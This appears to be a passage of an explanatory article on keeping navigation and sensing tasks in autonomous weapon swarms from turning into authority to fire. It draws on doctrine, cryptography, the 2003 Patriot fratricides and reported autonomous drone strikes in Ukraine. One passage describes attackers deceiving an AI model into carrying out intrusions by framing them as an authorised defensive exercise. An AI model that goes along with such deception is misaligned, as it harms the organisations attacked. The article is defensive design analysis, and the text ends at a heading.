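# Authenticated mission authorities in autonomous swarms: keeping navigation and sensing tasks from becoming authority to engage

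## Engagement authority, and what a signature can prove

A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate by software. The vehicles may fly, drive or float. An operator or small crew gives the group a task, such as searching a valley or watching a strait, and onboard programs determine where each vehicle goes, what it observes and which one relays radio traffic. Some vehicles carry only cameras, others carry weapons, and the ground crew can fit some designs with either before launch.

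Before a mission, the commander gives each vehicle a mission authority, which is the set of actions it may take. Engagement authority is narrower. It is a commander's permission to decide on the use of force against a target. A vehicle can have a wide mission authority that includes no engagement. But both permissions are stored as settings in the same software, often within reach of the same radio link, so mission authority can become engagement authority without anyone deciding that it should. Preventing this draws on military rules about who may order force and on cryptography that lets a machine check who sent it a message.

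### From navigation to engagement

The work of an armed swarm forms a ladder of tasks.

| Task | What the vehicle does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Moves to a place or holds a pattern | Its own position |
| Sense | Points a camera, radar or radio receiver | Raw data |
| Classify | Compares the data with known categories | A label such as "truck", usually with a confidence score |
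| Track | Follows the same object over time | A continually updated position and speed |
| Nominate | Puts the object forward for attack | An entry on a list of candidate targets |
| Engage | Uses force, lethal or not | An effect on the target |

Other lists divide the steps a little differently. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, separates navigating, transmitting, nominating a target, tracking it, recommending an engagement and executing one. The order of the middle steps can also vary, since a vehicle may track an object before any software has classified it.

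On either list, the earlier tasks produce inputs for the later ones. A guided weapon needs a position, a label and a track, and a reconnaissance swarm already produces all three. Engineers who have built a good reconnaissance swarm have therefore built much of an attack swarm, and if the vehicles also carry weapons, the missing piece may be a single command to a release mechanism. Technical difficulty is a poor barrier between reconnaissance and firing, so the barrier has to come from permission.

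### Who may decide to fire

Air defence doctrine clearly sets out who holds permission to engage, because crews may have seconds to act and the object on the radar may be an airliner. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US doctrine publication JP 3-01, divides the decision among several authorities. Identification authority is the power to assign an identity, such as friendly or hostile, to an unknown contact. Commit authority lets a headquarters tell its forces to prepare, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept the contact or having a missile battery track and target it. Engagement authority permits the decision to engage, and it starts with the joint force commander, who may delegate it.

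JP 3-01 states that "Commit authority does not imply engagement authority." Even where one unit holds both, the decision to engage remains separate. As a conflict goes on, the commander may delegate commit authority to lower levels but keep engagement authority higher up, so that a junior headquarters does not accidentally escalate the fighting. In a swarm, closing on an object, tracking it and pointing a weapon at it are likewise only preparation, and do not give a vehicle authority to engage.

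Delegation can differ by type of target. In JP 3-01's example, the lowest-level short-range units may engage cruise missiles and uncrewed aircraft on their own authority, while the decision on enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or above. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* adds that where identification is difficult, a ground radar and control centre may be the lowest tactical level with engagement authority. The air defence commander must specify the conditions and limits of any such delegation. When authority moves temporarily from one element to another, both elements and the units below them acknowledge the transfer.

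Identification is separate from engagement authority, and doctrine already accepts that machines may identify contacts. Patriot missile batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system can classify them automatically. JP 3-01 lists the risks as mistaken identity, friendly fire and the engagement of civilians.

A further control, the weapons control status, sets the conditions under which units may fire in a given area and period:

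- Weapons free is the least restrictive status. Units may engage any target that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight is the normal status. Units may fire only on targets identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold is the most restrictive. Units may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority.

All three weapons control statuses apply within the rules of engagement, the commander's standing directions on when force is allowed. Under what JP 3-01 calls centralised control, a firing unit must also get permission from a higher echelon to engage each track, so the status alone is never enough.

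The statuses can tie identification closely to firing. Suppose a unit with delegated engagement authority is under weapons tight and detects a contact it can't identify. It may not fire. If a sensor then labels the contact hostile, the unit may fire, even though nobody with engagement authority has done anything new. In a crewed battery, a person still decides whether to launch after the contact is labeled, but in a swarm the same rule may run as code. The authority to label contacts then becomes, in effect, part of the authority to fire on them.

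US forces generally pass the weapons control status by voice and tactical chat rather than over data links, so a person has to hear or read it. An uncrewed vehicle has nobody on board to do that, so it must receive the status as data, in a form it can check.

These terms come from doctrine for defending airspace, whereas a swarm that attacks objects on the ground falls under targeting doctrine, which organises the work differently. The wording here is also from the 2017 edition of JP 3-01. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* refers to a newer edition dated 6 April 2023, and a specification should take its exact wording from that edition.

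### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Doctrine tells commanders how to distribute authority to engage, and a separate policy governs autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input.

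The central requirement of the 2023 text is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It leaves open how much judgment is appropriate and does not require a person to approve every shot. A clause more useful to engineers requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A system that cannot keep to those constraints must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. This clause is already close to a machine rule because it sets limits, a condition and a required action on failure.

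The directive also requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. A substantial change to the algorithms, intended missions or intended targets can take the weapon outside that approval, and it must then be reviewed again. One exemption relevant to swarms covers operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against equipment rather than people.

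The directive excludes unarmed platforms, which makes sense for a single camera drone. In a swarm, however, an unarmed scout may find, label and track the object that an armed neighbour then attacks, and whether the directive covers the scout depends on what counts as part of the "weapon system". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), discusses treating the whole kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system, and notes that this would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions instead. For the narrow purpose of keeping sensing separate from engagement, treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system works better because the review would then cover the handover between scout and shooter.

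### National policy in 2026

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update it within 90 days and, as CSIS notes, to review it every year after that. One aim of the memorandum, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) raised concerns about any revision that would compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over force. Counted from the memorandum's date, the 90 days ended on 3 September. Tan's article of 24 July treated the update as still to come, and no public report of a new text had appeared by early October. The 2023 version is therefore the one to work from, with a check for a successor before anyone signs a contract. Congress may also add rules. Arms Control Association's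 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported committee approval in July.

There are other signs that requirements for human approval may loosen. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US joint targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current ones. In Britain, defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the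 Financial Times. Other NATO countries are debating similar changes, while international negotiations on autonomous weapons continue.

These proposals do not abolish the distinction between a vehicle permitted to fire and one sent only to observe, but they would remove some of the people who now review individual shots. Preventing unauthorized shots would then depend more on the limits set before launch and on how the vehicle checks them.

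### What a receiver can conclude from a message

Those means are cryptographic, and people regularly expect too much of them. It is safest to judge each tool by what it gives the receiver good reason to believe.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called its digest. The commonly used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest. Changing one character of the file produces a digest that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest. A crew can check the copy of a mission file on a vehicle by computing its digest and comparing it with the correct one from a trusted list. If the two match, the copy is intact. The digest alone doesn't show where a file came from, because anyone who alters the file can compute a new digest and send both.

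A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key *k* that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) over the message *m*. The receiver repeats the computation with its own copy of *k* and accepts the message if the tags match. Matching tags indicate that some holder of *k* produced the message and that no outsider has changed it since. If only two parties hold *k*, the receiver can identify the sender because it can rule itself out as the source.

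If fifty vehicles and a ground station share one key, any vehicle, or an enemy who extracts the key from a wreck, can produce authentication tags that the other vehicles will accept as the ground station's. A separate key for every pair of vehicles removes that weakness but requires 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 keys in this example, not counting those shared with the ground station. When a key is shared, an investigator also cannot show from a tag alone who gave an order, because every holder of the key could have made the tag.

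A public-key signature scheme uses two keys. The commander's device keeps a private key *sk* and signs a message *m* by computing *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Every vehicle carries the matching public key *pk* and runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. The public key can check signatures but cannot make them, so a captured vehicle does not give its captor the commander's signing key. A yes means that someone able to use *sk* signed exactly the bytes in *m*, and an investigator can repeat the check months later and get the same result. But a thief who has the private key can also make valid signatures, and verification cannot distinguish them from the owner's.

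The vehicle still has to know whose public key it holds. It learns this from a certificate, which is a signed statement by an issuer that a given public key belongs to a given person, unit or device until a given date. The ground crew loads the issuer's own public key before launch, and the vehicle uses it to check certificates it receives later. If a certificate passes, the vehicle can conclude that the issuer vouched for the link between key and name, though this is weaker evidence of the link if the issuer was careless.

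Even when every check succeeds, a signature doesn't prove that a message is recent or true. An enemy can record a signed order on Monday and replay it on Tuesday, and the signature will verify both times, so the signed bytes need to include a counter or an expiry time that the vehicle also checks. A valid signature on a scout's report that an object is a missile launcher shows which scout's key signed the report, but the object may still be a water tanker.

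### A genuine order from the wrong person

Authentication means checking who sent a message and that nobody altered it. Authorisation means checking that the sender is permitted this action.

A captain runs the sensor cell for a swarm. Her commander has given her only identification authority. She sees a launcher on her screen, is sure of what it is, and sends a signed message ordering vehicle 12 to engage it. The vehicle checks her certificate against the issuer's key, verifies the signature, and confirms that the counter is new. The captain is who she claims to be, she meant to send the order, and she may well be right about the launcher.

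Vehicle 12 should still refuse, because nobody with engagement authority delegated that authority to this captain for this kind of target, at this place and time. The software has to check for that delegation as well as the signature. If it checks only the signature, the weapon fires, and the log shows valid authentication at every step, with no intruder or forged message involved. Stronger encryption or a longer key would not prevent this, because the system lacks a record of who may order what and a component that checks that record before the weapon can act.

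### Legal authority and permission state

Even a complete record of that kind would not give the vehicle authority of its own. Directive 3000.09 places the duty of care on the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons, and requires them to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Oktenli likewise writes in a Modern War Institute opinion piece that commanders and operators have legal authority and a weapon does not. He says the weapon has an "engineering permission state", the set of actions that its software can execute without fresh human input. The term does not come from doctrine, but engineers can inspect the state it describes.

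*A*(*t*) is the set of actions that people with the legal power to do so have authorised for a vehicle at time *t*, and *P*(*t*) is the set its permission state allows. If *P* omits an action in *A*, the vehicle refuses something its commander wanted, and the mission suffers. If *P* includes an action outside *A*, the vehicle can use force that nobody entitled to authorise it has allowed. *P*(*t*) must therefore stay within *A*(*t*) throughout the mission.

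This rule is harder to follow than to write down, because authorities and vehicle permissions change by different means. A commander can withdraw an authority immediately with one spoken sentence, but the permission state on a vehicle forty kilometres away does not change until the vehicle receives a message it can check or a limit already on board takes effect.

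## Finding the paths from a navigation or sensing task to the use of force

Anyone who specifies or judges a swarm first needs to identify every way a vehicle can come to fire, so that its permissions can be kept within what its commanders have authorised. The reviewer starts at the weapon and works backwards, listing every signal that can cause an effect, such as a release command, a signal that arms a fuze or a steering command that dives the vehicle into its target. For each signal, she lists the components that can send it, and for each component, the inputs that make it do so. At every step, she asks who permitted it. She stops when she reaches a person with engagement authority who took the decision, or when the chain ends without one.

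A chain from a navigation or sensing task to the use of force can exist even when every component works. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, applied an accident model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which serious accidents can come from the way working components interact. For each safety rule, the analyst checks whether anyone assigned a component to enforce it and, if so, whether that component exercised enough control. If a component failed to enforce a rule, engineers can fix the component, but if nobody assigned the rule to a component, they first have to do that.

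Five mechanisms are worth looking for by name, because each can pass an ordinary test of whether the software works as designed.

### A change of readiness that also fires

The clearest case predates armed swarms. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Patriot fires interceptors from the ground at aircraft and missiles. A crew member must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system launches unless a crew member stops it.

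*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. Hawley, an Army psychologist, led the service's work on operator vigilance after the losses. Eleven days before the F/A-18 was shot down, another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado, and commanders apparently wanted another check before any further launch. Batteries therefore put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system could still decide to engage a track, but no launcher was ready to fire.

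Then the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode and needed only a ready launcher to fire, so the first one available engaged. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

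Other accounts differ on three points.

- **What the radar showed.** Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, wrote that the system misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. The US Central Command summary, as it appears in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a mirror copy of an NBC report, also has two batteries mistaking the jet for a missile. These versions may be compatible with the 2017 one, since interference could have produced the track that the batteries misread.
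- **Who fired.** AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* has an operator firing two missiles. The Central Command summary has the command centre ordering a battery to "launch status", after which two interceptors launched, and leaves open whether a person or the system launched them. Hawley's version deserves more weight on this point because he worked on the Army's own assessment, while the database entry wrongly gives the Patriot system to the Navy.
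- **Who was at fault.** Central Command found that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered that unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

According to Hawley, the firing rule had three conditions: automatic mode, a track classed as a missile, and a ready launcher. As an illustration, if each condition is either met or unmet, there are eight combinations. The weapon fires in one of them. In three others, only one condition is unmet, and whoever changes it fires the weapon, whatever the command is called. Standby was a safeguard only as long as everyone who could end it remembered that doing so could fire the weapon.

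A simple test is to set every firing condition except one to the value that allows firing, then change the last one. If the weapon releases, the command that made the change is a fire command and needs engagement authority. In a swarm, the changes to test include "arm", "resume mission", a switch to a self-defence mode, permissions that return automatically after jamming ends, and a change of software. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the YFQ-44A, a US Air Force uncrewed jet, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight. A list of fire commands made for one program might not hold for the other.

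After the F/A-18 loss, US commanders barred crews from setting launchers to fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot in 2004. Its full report is classified, but Hawley quotes its public recommendation to move towards "a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy". Both measures require a separate human decision to engage, however ready the system is.

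### A label that software reads as permission

The loss of the Tornado on 22 March 2003 had a different cause. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. In McCarthy's timeline, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and received no answer. The Patriot crew then fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

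The label brought the aircraft under the self-defence exception, which applies even under weapons hold, so the crew could fire without asking anyone. The aircraft also sent no identification reply. British investigators presumed a fault in its identification equipment, so a broken transponder may have helped a friendly aircraft qualify as a target.

The classifier's weakness was already known from a series of operational tests, described in Hawley's 2007 report, in which Patriot's engagement logic misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully address the problem, and warnings about it did not reach operator training. Crews still believed that the system would not misclassify aircraft as missiles. Two of the 11 engagements that US Patriot units carried out in the campaign hit friendly aircraft.

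Where a swarm runs its firing rule as code, a reviewer can look for a place where the classifier's output feeds straight into the firing condition and no field records whose authority the vehicle is using. She can also replay a recorded track and change only the label, say from "truck" to "launcher", without sending any new order. If the weapon then becomes able to fire, either a commander has already issued a standing permission to attack launchers or the label is acting as the permission. If there is a standing permission, the reviewer should be able to find it and see who signed it.

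Engineers can widen this path without changing anything marked "weapon". Suppose the software accepts a label at 90 per cent confidence, and a sensor team lowers the threshold to 70 per cent (illustrative figures) so that a search misses fewer objects. If the firing rule uses the same label, the team has also enlarged the set of things the vehicle may attack. Adding a category to the classifier can have the same effect. Any threshold or category list that a firing rule uses is therefore part of the engagement permission, and somebody with the authority to grant that permission has to approve changes to it.

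### An order that names an area and leaves the target open

An operator can give a valid order that leaves more undecided than it appears to. On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line, and one killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the strike, which was based on information from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. Officials said the memory was unencrypted, so specialists could read the stored terrain images used for navigation and the code showing what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

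People chose the petrol station, loaded the route, trained the software on certain categories and launched the drones. The software chose the final aim point on arrival, most likely the propane tanks. Hindustan Times reports that the drone missed and struck the wall of an apartment building, where people were sheltering. The deaths are therefore weak evidence that the software picked a wrong object, because it may have picked what its makers trained it to pick and then failed to hit it.

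The claim that the drone picked a target is credible, but it depends on Ukraine's reading of the code. The missing antenna proves little by itself because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone can fly a programmed route without a radio. The code is stronger evidence, but the modules that reporters photographed came from two other drones, and the wreckage of the drone in the fatal attack does not appear in the Times article. Outlook India notes that the assessment is Ukrainian and that Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

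There is much less evidence for the battlefield test near Bakhmut. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, says that ten quadcopters killed Russian soldiers there in about mid-2024 with no human direction. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that the makers programmed them to fly several kilometres to a designated area and then enter an attack mode. There was no video feed or control link. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, puts the death toll at two or more. Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the claim, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes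 that Kyiv has not confirmed it.

In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, questions whether the drones selected targets at all, because reports describe them as preprogrammed. The program may have held only a route to the area, leaving onboard software to find something to attack, or it may have held the coordinates of known positions, in which case people had chosen the targets and the drones flew to them. Without a video feed, outside observers could not have told which design was used.

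| Decision | Operator designates the target, software guides the last stretch | Zaporizhzhia, on the investigators' account | Bakhmut, on the maker's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | People | People | People |
| Kind of target | People | People, through training | Anything found in the area |
| Particular object | People | Software | Software, unless people loaded coordinates |
| Final flight | Software | Software | Software |

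Both armies routinely use the arrangement in the first column. In one example from Salon, a Ukrainian drone lost its radio link in November 2025 but still struck a probable tank that its operator had already selected.

People had already picked the site, so the Zaporizhzhia software may have made only a small choice. McAuliffe calls it a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting. How small the choice was depends on whether anything confined the software to that site. If it would have accepted a propane tank behind a house two streets away, the operators' order also covered that tank, though none of them had considered it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they "selected a target category, not a victim."

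An order that gives a place and perhaps a time, but no target, is a warning sign. A reviewer can ask the person who gives such an order what the vehicle will attack and what it will leave alone, then test the software on those objects in simulation. If the software's behavior differs from the person's answers, the software is making a choice that the order left open. Even a careful answer doesn't help if the permission can't express it, so limits on area and target class need to be precise enough for a machine to check.

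### Harmless steps that add up to an attack

Burak Oktenli argues in a Modern War Institute article that checking actions separately misses the danger, because the harm comes from their sequence. He describes an autonomous operation as a string of steps that each look permissible ("move here, scan that, open this"). A control that judges each step alone will approve all of them, and a machine may make hundreds of these small decisions a minute.

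His main example is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI model did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations. The argument is strong in this case because an intrusion has no final step comparable to pulling a trigger. Each command is the same kind of act as the ones before it, and acts such as searching a network or testing a password are ordinary in many legitimate jobs.

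A missile or a gun does have a final command. An enforcement gate, the component through which every weapon command must pass, can block that command however harmless the earlier steps looked, without analyzing the plan behind them. If a vehicle has moved, scanned, classified and tracked without ever receiving permission to engage, the gate stops the sequence before the weapon fires. Oktenli's objection is therefore much weaker for a vehicle that fires its own weapon.

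But a check on the last step has limits. A one-way attack drone is itself the munition, and its last step is a steering command much like the earlier ones. For such a drone, the gate also has to control the fuze, but even then the unarmed airframe can hurt people it hits.

More seriously, someone outside the swarm may fire the weapon. Suppose one vehicle photographs a road, another labels an object on it as a launcher, and a third relays the coordinates to an artillery battery, which fires. None of the three vehicles sent a weapon command, and none may carry a weapon, so no gate in the swarm had a command to refuse. The F/A-18 case shows how such reports can influence the people who receive them. According to NBC News Clone, both batteries told the command centre that they had detected an incoming missile, and the centre acted on that. Two reports look like confirmation, but if the same interference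 affected both radars, the reports repeated a single error.

By elimination, Oktenli's remedy for sequences of actions is to make the required authority depend on what an action affects. A vehicle might reposition or collect more sensor data on its own, while a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's approval. This is sensible, but the rule still applies to one action at a time, although with better information about the target. It doesn't stop a low-stakes sensor report from becoming the basis of a high-stakes decision elsewhere.

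A more direct answer is to require permission for nomination, which means sending a track to someone who can fire on it. This permission would be separate from permission to collect the data. The message would include the sensor readings behind the track's label, so that the recipient could tell when two reports came from the same source. The receiving unit would also need its own engagement authority, because a scout's report cannot grant it. Reviewers should therefore trace every sensor output to its last recipient, including recipients outside the swarm.

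### A component that lends its rights to the wrong requester

In the last mechanism, the weapon command comes from a component that is authorized to send it. Computer scientists call this component a confused deputy. It has broad rights because its work requires them, and it uses those rights to carry out requests from others with fewer rights, without checking what they are allowed to do.

Most swarm designs have some program that could turn a sensing request into an engagement command. For example, a task allocator assigns jobs to vehicles, so it is allowed to send any command to any of them. A scout that is only allowed to observe sends the allocator a request to give track 41 top priority. The allocator determines that the best way to deal with a top-priority track is to send armed vehicle 12, and it signs an engagement command. Vehicle 12 verifies that the signature is genuine and that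 the allocator is allowed to order an engagement, then fires. It does not check the scout's authority, because the command does not name the scout.

The captain in the sensor cell signed her order in her own name, so checking her rights would have been enough to show that vehicle 12 should refuse it. In this case the vehicle does check rights, but it checks those of the wrong party.

The intrusion described in Modern War Institute's article closely resembles a confused deputy problem. The attackers deceived the AI model into carrying out a hostile task by presenting it as an authorised defensive exercise. A confused deputy problem can also arise without deception or an enemy, since an honest scout and a badly designed allocator are enough to cause it. Oktenli's advice to put the binding check outside the AI system helps against deception, but an outside check that receives only the allocator's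 name will still approve the scout's request, as vehicle 12 did.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes engagement classes for which force can go ahead only when each designated officer's separately administered check returns an "allow" verdict, so that one compromised component cannot authorise force. That would stop an allocator from acting alone. How much it helps against a confused allocator depends on what the checks receive. Any of them can catch the error if each gets the original request and the scout's permissions, but they may all approve the same mistake if they get only the allocator's command for vehicle 12.

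A component may be a confused deputy if it can send weapon commands and also takes requests from components that can't. The reviewer should test each such component by sending it a request from the least privileged member of the swarm and seeing whose permissions the vehicle finally checks. The fix is to pass the requester's permissions along with the request and have the deputy act under those instead of its own.

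### The path table

A reviewer can record all of this in one table, with a row for each way a weapon command can arise. The entries below are invented for a swarm of armed and unarmed vehicles and include both good and bad answers.

| Trigger | Component that sends the weapon command | Permission relied on | Who granted it | What happens if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator sends "resume mission" | Weapon controller, left in automatic mode | A mode setting from before launch | Ground crew, without engagement authority | Not checked; the weapon fires |
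| Label changes from "unknown" to "launcher" | Onboard targeting software | Signed permission to engage launchers in area B until 14:00 | The commander, by name | The vehicle holds fire and reports |
| Vehicle reaches its search area | Target-selection software | The search order | Operator with sensing authority only | Not checked; the software attacks the best match |
| Scout sends a track to an artillery battery | The battery's fire control | The battery's own order to engage | Its commander, by name | The battery does not fire |
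| Scout asks for priority on a track | Task allocator | The allocator's right to command every vehicle | The installer, during setup | The allocator uses its own rights; the weapon fires |

The entry under "Who granted it" must name a person or a post. An entry such as "default", "the classifier" or "inherited from the previous mode" means the reviewer has found a path on which nobody made the decision. The named person must also have held engagement authority for that kind of target, at that place and time. The ground crew in the first row, for example, had a legitimate job but could not grant the authority the controller relied on.

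The last column should be filled in from a test, because design documents record only what engineers intended, and the tactical director's order in 2003 had an effect he did not intend. The tester removes the permission, leaves everything else in the state most favourable to firing, and produces the trigger. The test passes only if the weapon does nothing or the vehicle refers the decision to someone authorised to make it.

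The table describes one version of the software with one set of weapons fitted. Small Wars Journal observes that military institutions write their rules for an asset before they buy it, while an update a week later can expand its capabilities. A new classifier category, a different autonomy program or a changed payload can add a row to the table, so the reviewer has to repeat the search backwards from the weapon after any such change.

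## Writing limits on area, time, target class and force

Any officer would understand the order "Search the coast this morning and leave everything alone", but a vehicle couldn't check it, because software can only compare something written in a permission with something the vehicle measures or counts. Four comparisons cover most of what a commander needs to restrict: where the vehicle may act, when, against which class of target, and with how much force. Each takes only a few lines of code, but the measurements are harder to get right. A vehicle usually measures time very accurately and its position fairly accurately, but it often misidentifies the objects its sensors detect.

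### Where the four limits come from

These limits come largely from diplomacy. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, and gave the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's 2023 report called on states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. A later draft, quoted by the campaign group Article 36 (2025), added the "scale of the operation", which is hard to turn into code. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, is more helpful because it breaks scale down into types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously, which a machine can count.

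That draft also asks states to confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to ensure that it cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A limit that the vehicle's own software can relax would fail the second requirement.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has recommended limits on target type, duration, area and scale since 2021. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the last round of talks, went further by asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting all others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier negotiating drafts had contained the second rule, but negotiators had since removed it.

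The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced late changes and that important paragraphs had been lost, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A specification should therefore take its wording from the final report and treat the December draft as background. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

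The treaty's Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but it did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The conference decides by consensus, so a single objection would have blocked agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was still open, while the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

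No treaty on autonomous weapons will require limits on area, time, target class and force before 2028, and one may not do so even then. The existing law of war still applies. So does Directive 3000.09 for American systems, which requires an engagement to stay within the time, area and other constraints that the commander intended. A buyer who wants all four limits has to write them into the contract.

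A permission should include a separate field for whether a vehicle may use force to protect itself, and a blank field should mean no. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the talks, Türkiye understands that the paragraph on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation raises no difficulty, but self-protection does, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was also firing in self-defence.

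### Area

The permission lists the latitude and longitude of each corner of a polygon, along with minimum and maximum permitted heights. To test a position, software draws a line from it in any fixed direction. If the line crosses an odd number of the polygon's sides, the position is inside the polygon.

Height is harder to specify because it needs a reference. A satellite receiver first calculates height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, which differs from mean sea level by tens of metres in some places and by about 100 m at the extreme. A barometer gives height from air pressure, and near sea level an error of one hectopascal in the pressure setting changes the reading by about 8 m. Height above the ground also requires a terrain map. If the permission gives "50 to 150 m" without a reference, two vehicles can obey it at quite different heights.

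The vehicle must also start turning before it reaches the boundary, leaving a margin for position error, reaction time and turning distance. For example, a small aircraft flying straight at the boundary at 20 m/s might have a position error of up to 15 m, software that takes half a second to react, and a need for 40 m to turn parallel to the line.

15 m + (20 m/s × 0.5 s) + 40 m = 65 m

The aircraft has to start its response when its estimated position is 65 m inside the boundary. A fixed-wing aircraft needs about 40 m to turn at that speed in a 45-degree bank.

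That sum is for still air. With a 10 m/s wind behind it, the aircraft crosses the ground at 30 m/s and travels 15 m in half a second. It must also turn past parallel to the boundary and partly into the wind, because otherwise the wind keeps carrying it towards the line. On the same assumptions, the turn then takes about 77 m and the whole margin grows to about 107 m (illustrative). An aircraft given only the still-air margin would cross the boundary in this wind.

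The margin also limits how small an area can be. A 65 m margin on every side of a strip 10 km by 4 km leaves over 95 per cent of it usable. In a corridor 200 m wide, the same margin leaves 70 m down the middle, and a corridor 130 m wide or less has no usable area. The receiver's error must also very rarely exceed the 15 m allowed for it. Manufacturers often quote the error a receiver stays within 95 per cent of the time, which is not strict enough for a boundary with a school on the far side.

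For a weapon, the target's position matters most. An armed vehicle can hover well inside its polygon and fire at something outside it, so the polygon has to contain the expected point of impact as well. The vehicle estimates that point from its own position and the direction of its camera, and small errors in direction become large ones on the ground. In an illustrative case, a vehicle is 100 m up and its camera is aimed at an object 1,000 m away. If the camera points one degree lower than the software's estimate, the software will place the object more than 200 m too far out. Engagement areas therefore need their own margin, which depends on range and height and will usually be larger than the flight margin.

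### False satellite positions

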